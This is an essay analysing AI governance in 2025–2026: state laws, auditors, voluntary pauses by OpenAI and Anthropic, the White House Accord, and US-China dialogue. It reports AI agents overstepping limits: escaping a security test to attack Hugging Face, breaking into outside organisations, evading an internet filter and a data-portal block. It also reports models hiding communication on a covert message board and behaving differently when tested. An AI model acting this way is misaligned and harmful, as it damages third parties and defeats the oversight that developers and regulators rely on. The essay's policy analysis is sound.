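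Lobbying helps explain the gap. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions after pressure from technology companies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on older state law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but not those who report a danger that is legal.

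California has begun to build a profession of outside AI auditors. Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 create a register that anyone selling AI audits must join and a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors. Developers don't have to hire either kind, though an audit may reduce their liability if their AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up the scheme and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier developers.

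Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have a financial interest in the result. Their independence will be hard to protect because the field is so small. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

Even an independent auditor may be misled by a model's test results. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design, though this is one analyst's judgement. Rost's more important point is that recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a developer can report its results honestly and still be wrong about the danger. This problem applies to the laws as well.

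Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The company wants the US government to be able to block dangerous models, and it wants fines tied to worldwide revenue. Anthropic had said it couldn't hold back alone, and the rule it is asking for would also restrain its competitors. A leading developer may find such a rule easier to meet than its rivals would, but that doesn't make the rule bad.

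Federal politics makes this unlikely for now. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them with a weaker national law. State laws may therefore be no more durable than a treaty that a president can leave.

### Foreign developers

These laws apply to any company that sells in the jurisdiction, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer that offers a large enough model in Europe must obey the AI Act and appoint a representative there. Signing the code of practice is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act still apply to it. Most large American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

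Some rivals' models fall below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a thirtieth of California's threshold and about a third of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Newer models use more compute, but better training methods will weaken the thresholds by reducing the compute a capable model needs.

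California can fine a company that has offices and customers in the state, as nearly every leading American developer does. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with neither, and people can still download its models without buying anything if the weights are public. These laws could therefore serve some of the purposes of a treaty among the American companies, by giving them the same duty to disclose and some assurance about one another. They can't give the American or Chinese government any assurance about the other's military laboratories, which sell nothing in either market.

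## The 2026 slowdowns by AI companies

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed work that no law prohibited. Two companies in a single year are too few to show how often voluntary restraint works, but their pauses are the first evidence of what a frontier developer loses by holding back and how its rivals respond.

### From the July break-ins to the White House Accord

In June, Anthropic said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

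In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only then that models in training had been sharing what amounted to a message board for months. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Employees of AI companies also published an open letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for preparations for a possible slowdown. It had more than 1,300 signatures, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

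On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

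Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after one of the company's researchers resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists the three steps Amodei proposed. Developers would let in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but said "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run likely to make a model much more capable.

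OpenAI had to slow down again within two weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got around the company's internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

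On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board review is looser than the others, as the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

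The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. No Chinese company has signed. The public will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor by December 31, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor found anything wrong, because the companies choose their own auditors and the December milestones don't include publishing the findings.

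### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described similar steps Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The reasons, given in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. Amodei denied that any safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough.

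He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the 6 to 12 months by which he thinks American companies lead Chinese ones.

Much of Anthropic's work continued. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to making them safer, with more than 100 others to follow, and began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. It has held back some newer models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

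The delay probably costs Anthropic much more than it benefits the world. Anthropic could lose six weeks' sales of its next model, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. He used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and considers the result a slight underestimate. Researchers can keep improving methods and existing models while they wait, so starting one training run later may not delay dangerous systems by much.

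### A wait before AI helps build AI

Amodei's proposed law addresses this problem more directly. He considers it dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement, which he calls full recursive self-improvement. The law would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

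Suppose a developer finishes a much better model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers would keep using the previous model until the end of April, while staff studied the new one and checked it for signs that it was deceiving them. If the new model then helped to produce an even better one, another wait would begin. The delays add up, but each slows the developer less than it seems to, because the old model remains useful.

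Two estimates suggest how much time this would buy:

| Length of wait | Lifland: AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: AI automates nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates aren't independent. Lifland also generously assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In his first essay, Amodei hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but on these figures the waiting period would gain about a third of a year.

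A compulsory wait might still make cheating easier to catch, and so reduce the danger of secret progress that Fudenberg and Koh identified. It would give an outside evaluator two or three months to report a new model before the model could help its developer pull ahead. The evaluator would have to know that the model existed and be able to tell safety research from capability research. Anthropic currently makes that distinction for itself, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains.

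The rest of the proposal would also cover more of what companies do internally than Anthropic's request in June for a power to block dangerous models. Amodei now wants risk assessments whenever a developer begins training a frontier model or using one internally, compulsory tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, and a power to block training as well as release. The final principle would tie progress in capability to progress in safety. Amodei prefers to do this by stopping models that cross a capability threshold without better safeguards, while Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Compliance with a cap would be easier to measure, since an inspector can count chips much more easily than judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

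### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people could lose control of even an AI that shared human values perfectly if it became far more intelligent than they are. They therefore want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

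OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures even though competitors could learn from them.

Perplexity would be a poor basis for an agreement between rivals unless they first agreed how to calculate it. If one company's model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. If another company's model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, even though both models give the whole word the same probability. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that figures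 from different developers are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints. The missing details include where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Without them, the proposal is an attempt to start a norm. But it identifies the right obstacle, since OpenAI complains that it paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

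### Evaluators with desks and badges

Embedded evaluators are the most developed answer to that complaint. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, badges and company laptops so that they could follow a developer's safety work day to day. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside large banks. An evaluator with this access could confirm when pre-training began, see which model the researchers were using during a waiting period, and compare the company's announcements with its internal records.

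Very few evaluators have this kind of access. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and in November he wrote that the work had begun. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog describes the access that the testing organisation METR has at Anthropic as the only demonstrated example. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow, but OpenAI did not appear to have admitted any by early December. The Accord's external auditors could have a similar role, or they could be accountants who visit once a year.

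The same reader points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. A company loses little by admitting evaluators while their findings are mild, but may restrict their access once a report would delay a valuable model. Another reader replies that companies taking part in an earlier METR risk report could black out findings and drop out, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of entry and can arrive unannounced. With a similar right, evaluators would no longer depend on the company's permission. Until then, a sudden withdrawal of access would at least warn outsiders, if the evaluator were free to announce it.

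### What the pauses cost, and who could check

A pause shows less restraint if the company needed it anyway. A developer whose agents break into other people's systems would have to stop and fix the agents even if it had no rivals, because customers would leave and victims might sue.

| Step | Did an incident come first? | Known cost | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, February–June | No | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | No general release |
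| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Yes | Two weeks, plus a delay to its largest run | Only its announcement |
| Anthropic pauses outside tests and some training, summer | Yes | Several weeks of that work | Only its announcement |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Yes | No figure | Only its announcement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Lost sales | No release |
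| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | No, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Only its announcement |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | No | 14 days per model | Nothing, unless evaluators report it |

OpenAI seems to have paused mostly to fix problems. The pauses were still costly, and a more reckless company might have continued, but they give little reason to expect OpenAI to stop when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Some customers would probably have bought a very capable model that occasionally exceeded its instructions, but others would have been furious when it did.

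Anthropic's pre-training delay is better evidence of restraint if Amodei's account is accurate. But Anthropic also had a selfish reason to wait, since a thief who copied the new model's weights would have taken its most valuable product. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the company may have finished one pre-training run and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. The planned November date was never public, so rivals have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the delay.

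The 14-day wait is a smaller step but a clearer example of restraint, because Anthropic is giving up immediate use of its best research tool when it has no fault to fix and no product to protect. It is also the easiest step to abandon, since nobody outside the company would notice if a team started using the tool on the tenth day.

None of these steps depended on what a rival did. They were therefore more generous than the conditional promises to delay that Anthropic adopted in February, but they gave rivals no particular reason to respond. Eisenhower's conditional offer on nuclear tests gave the other side something to lose by continuing to test, whereas a competitor that ignored Anthropic's delay simply gained six weeks.

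### Who followed

Rivals were much quicker to endorse restraint than to practise it. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". By mid-September OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were privately discussing a joint body to set safety standards, according to a report relayed by International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

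Google nevertheless released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google may already have met the standards that Anthropic was pausing to reach, but outsiders couldn't tell. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. xAI doesn't appear to have paused, despite Musk's support. Chinese developers don't appear to have paused either, and Xiaomi released a new family of models in September.

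The two companies that paused kept selling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. These releases don't prove that the pauses were fake, because a pause in training affects products months later, but for the same reason the companies hadn't yet borne most of the commercial cost.

Amodei believes that competition can also spread good behaviour. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Companies that ignore such a norm risk losing skilled researchers, who are scarce, and this might explain why Altman matched the evaluator pledge so quickly. But the only evidence is Amodei's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's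 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

The usual defence of staying at the front of AI development is a comparison of risks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent. The numbers are invented, and every developer can believe that the higher figure applies to it. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a pause by the leader would make its rivals feel safe enough to slow down too.

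### Self-interest and competition law

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear so that it could shape regulation in its own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. A big company can pay for lawyers and auditors, and get through a 90-day wait, more easily than a small one. The accusation gained force in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise how the bill dealt with state laws.

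The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and voters are already wary of the industry. Amodei's November proposal is also odd for a company seeking protection. Established companies usually lobby for a single national rule and less liability, but he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and doesn't want compliance with the law to shield companies from lawsuits. If Anthropic's lobbyists later accept a bill that blocks state laws, Sacks's accusation will look much stronger.

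Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. Eleven days later they rose about 8 per cent in early trading after news of the essay, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An index provider added the shares that day, forcing some funds to buy them, so the essay may explain little of the rise. But investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss, so the announcement alone would not pass Kydd's test of reassurance.

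Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which listed slower progress among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches, a severe critic of the company, accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. Securities law may therefore have done more than the essay to make the delay believable. OpenAI's financial restraint cost more, at least in the short term, because it postponed its own share sale this year while it worked on safety.

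Competition law is another problem, because American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise between OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look like a cartel's agreement to withhold products from customers. Each company may still slow down on its own, publish its reasons and hope that others do the same. A shared safety test is usually easier to defend than a shared production limit, though a court might still ask whether the test was a disguised way to keep prices up.

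Altman argues that developers needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work on safety. That is true of evaluators, safety cases and pauses by a single company. It is much less clear that it is true of OpenAI's own November proposal, in which rivals would agree on how capable their products could become. Amodei's law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute don't need to make an agreement with one another.

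### Why Amodei wants a law

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomes the Accord but argues that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public. He sees legislation as the only way to secure compliance across the industry.

Others think Amodei's proposal is far too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

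Even the milder law is unlikely to pass. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including the time an agency needs to write it and defend it in court. Another points out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. The employees' letter and Amodei's essays could matter most in such an emergency, because legislators would already have a plan.

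An American law would still leave China free to continue. Amodei proposes preserving the American lead by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. Lifland doubts the lead could ever be long enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and a country at most a year ahead can't wait that long unless its rival waits too.

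## Agreements between governments short of a treaty

The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI development together, but they have reached non-binding agreements on some smaller matters. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

Biden gave up nothing, because American policy since 2022 had already required a human to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar promises, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match them. China did so six months later, so announcing a step and inviting a rival to follow worked in this case, though neither side had to give up much. But the promise does not guard against the obvious danger that a president orders a launch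 because an AI warning system has wrongly detected incoming missiles. On any ordinary reading, the president would still be in control of that decision. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to see what part AI plays in them.

### One agreement, two texts

American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to begin a dialogue on AI, but they held no second round before Biden left office. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). Trade negotiators then took it over and held their first AI dialogue that September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the choice as practical because the trade teams already meet often and have a stable channel. The disadvantage is that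 either government can now bargain away a safety measure for a lower tariff or cancel the AI talks over a tariff increase.

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for messages about AI incidents. They issued no joint text, but the two governments' accounts, compared in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits", a bilateral channel for incidents and another exchange in November.

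The two accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry went on calling it AI. The name doesn't affect anyone's safety, but the disagreement shows how little the two sides had settled, and neither account defines an incident.

American officials were also careful to limit what they had agreed to. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

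The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be useful even between rivals, because a better test for dangerous behaviour helps the recipient without making its models more capable. But sharing a test could also help developers learn to pass it, so each side will probably keep its best tests secret.

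It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, eight days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In a Caixin commentary published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both articles appeared before the meeting was due, so they are evidence only of preparation.

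There is also little evidence that the channel works. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said he understood the channel was already running, according to China Central Television's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026). But in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. They could both be right if officials have done little more than exchange telephone numbers.

### What a warning would need

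Governments need a rule for when to use the channel. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led forum, counts more than 7,900 documented AI incidents worldwide in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019. That is over 20 a day, and most are of no interest to a foreign government.

The United States has proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, as Stan notes, but each government would decide for itself which incidents qualify. Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, suggested more specific triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed that a government send a warning when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical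 or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's trigger would cover a break-in that did no damage, so the other side would learn early what AI agents had become able to do. Chan's would lead to fewer messages over the channel, but some would arrive after the damage was done.

A government also has to hear about an incident before it can warn anyone. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got past a security block and entered a government data portal. OpenAI noticed only when it reviewed its records in August, and told Australia on 10 September, according to China Central Television. If the portal had been Chinese, even a perfect hotline would have gone unused for nearly three months. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a rule,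 but state officials decided that even OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell below its threshold.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a useful warning reveals to a rival what a system can do and which safeguard failed. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that expects the other to exploit its warnings will send them late, or leave out the details that would make them believable.

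Those details matter because an attacker would also claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing puts the chance that Washington ordered it at 20 per cent. If Washington merely says it was an accident, Beijing's estimate stays at 20 per cent. But suppose Washington hands over records of what the agents did, which it could supply after 90 per cent of real accidents but could fake convincingly after only 30 per cent of attacks. Beijing's estimate should then fall to (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 8 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the channel needs technical staff to exchange and judge evidence, as well as officials to answer calls.

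### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

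Bessent described the scope of the understanding in two ways. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation". The wider version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start a campaign. HuffPost Greece reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had agreed it was good to have safeguards, at least minimal ones, but that they "didn't get into definitions".

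Even a precise promise of human involvement might not prevent many mistakes. China Central Television, citing CNN, reports that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence report just before the operation and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot. The analyst's involvement had not kept the mistake out of the report, and the officer prevented the boarding because they had the time and authority to question the analyst's work.

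Armed forces hope to save time by using AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure may come to depend on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. A rule requiring an independent check before a strike would slow each side down, so it would be much better evidence of restraint than the understanding Bessent described.

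### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Wider meetings have produced much longer documents. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, companies promised to publish safety policies. The European Union and 27 governments, but not China's, also said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to discuss before the next summit.

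The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits, which more than 80 countries endorsed, this time including the United States. More countries signed as the promises about dangerous models became weaker.

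In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) called these events "pageantry" and correctly predicted that the Paris summit would favour economic growth over safety. The Seoul thresholds are the best evidence for her wider criticism, because governments set themselves a specific task with a deadline, missed it and suffered no consequence.

The same weakness would affect the pact on human control of AI that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for in late 2026. Xi already says that AI must stay under human control, and few leaders would disagree, so collecting signatures should be fairly easy. The pact would add something only if it required signatories to stop doing something specific, such as letting AI systems develop their successors without supervision.

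The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen shows how little a general consensus can mean. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that on 17 November the chair of the officials' meetings announced an "important consensus" on AI. Two days later, Trump told the leaders that he opposed any global regulation of AI.

### Shared tests and shared science

The summits' most useful results have been technical. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. An international network of such institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and China has not joined it.

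The network's institutes have run several joint tests. In one, they translated harmful requests into ten languages, including French and Telugu, and tried them on two publicly available models. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The institutes also found they couldn't always trust a second AI model to grade the answers, so people had to check them. A later exercise tested AI agents for leaking private information, committing fraud and hacking.

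These tests addressed an obstacle to any future agreement, because two laboratories can reach different results on the same model if they word the questions or count refusals differently. The tests didn't restrain anyone, since the institutes chose models they could easily obtain and no developer had to delay a release because of the results. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, and it now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. It survived the change of American president, perhaps partly because measurement is uncontroversial.

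The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. China and about 30 other countries and organisations supported the second edition, but the United States, which had supported the first, did not.

In the climate experiments described earlier, cooperation depended on knowing where the danger point was. The International AI Safety Report can't identify such a point for AI, because its experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might happen. It does give officials in rival countries a shared description of the evidence, which makes it harder for them to dismiss a risk as the other side's propaganda.

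The UN has set up a similar body with a broader membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to report every year but may not recommend policies or study military AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them.

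China also wants a permanent organisation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to help poorer countries use AI and to coordinate rules. The World Internet Conference presents this as a contribution to a system centred on the UN. Countries have a reason to join, since members could get technology and training, but the proposal doesn't require restraint in return. The United States is very unlikely to join a body in Shanghai, since it rejects even the UN's.

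### Measured against a treaty

None of these arrangements penalizes a breach or pays anyone for restraint, which are two of a treaty's five functions. They perform the other three to a small extent.

| Arrangement | Common rule | Evidence of compliance | Survival of a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Narrow but clear | None | Trump hasn't renounced it |
| Incident channel, 2026 | None yet | Only what each side reports | Untested |
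| Military understanding, 2026 | Vague and unwritten | None | Untested |
| Summit declarations | Broad principles | None | Content changed with the host and the US president |
| Institute network | Shared ways of testing | Results for a few models | Survived, with a new name |
| Safety Report and UN panel | None | Evidence on risks, not on countries' conduct | Continue without US support |

These arrangements may ease mistrust between rivals, but they don't reduce the gain from racing alone.

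### Small steps or an excuse

People who favour small steps often cite the hotline that Moscow and Washington opened in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. The Soviet navy had ships in the area, so it could check his claim by watching where the aircraft went. Beijing would find it much harder to check an American claim about what an AI agent was trying to do.

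China and the United States have a less encouraging precedent of their own, a 1998 agreement to hold regular talks on avoiding accidents between their ships and aircraft. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024 but have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. During the suspension, in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Even after more than 20 years, the talks stopped when the risk of a clash was rising.

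The AI talks have at least survived some strain. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The meeting went ahead, and Bessent said the scandal didn't come up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks talks are hard because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

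Critics suspect that modest agreements let leaders appear to act while doing little. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, accuses both governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action" at the Trump-Xi summit. The timing lends his criticism some support. After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump could announce a safety channel with China while telling Americans that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

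But an agreement gives leaders an excuse for inaction only if they would otherwise have had to do more. Trump had rejected guardrails before the summit, so the channel probably didn't replace any stronger American rule. The criticism applies better to the Seoul thresholds, because governments had named a specific measure and then let a general declaration replace it. Vague promises can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. A voter who hears that humans will control military AI may assume that someone has defined what that means.

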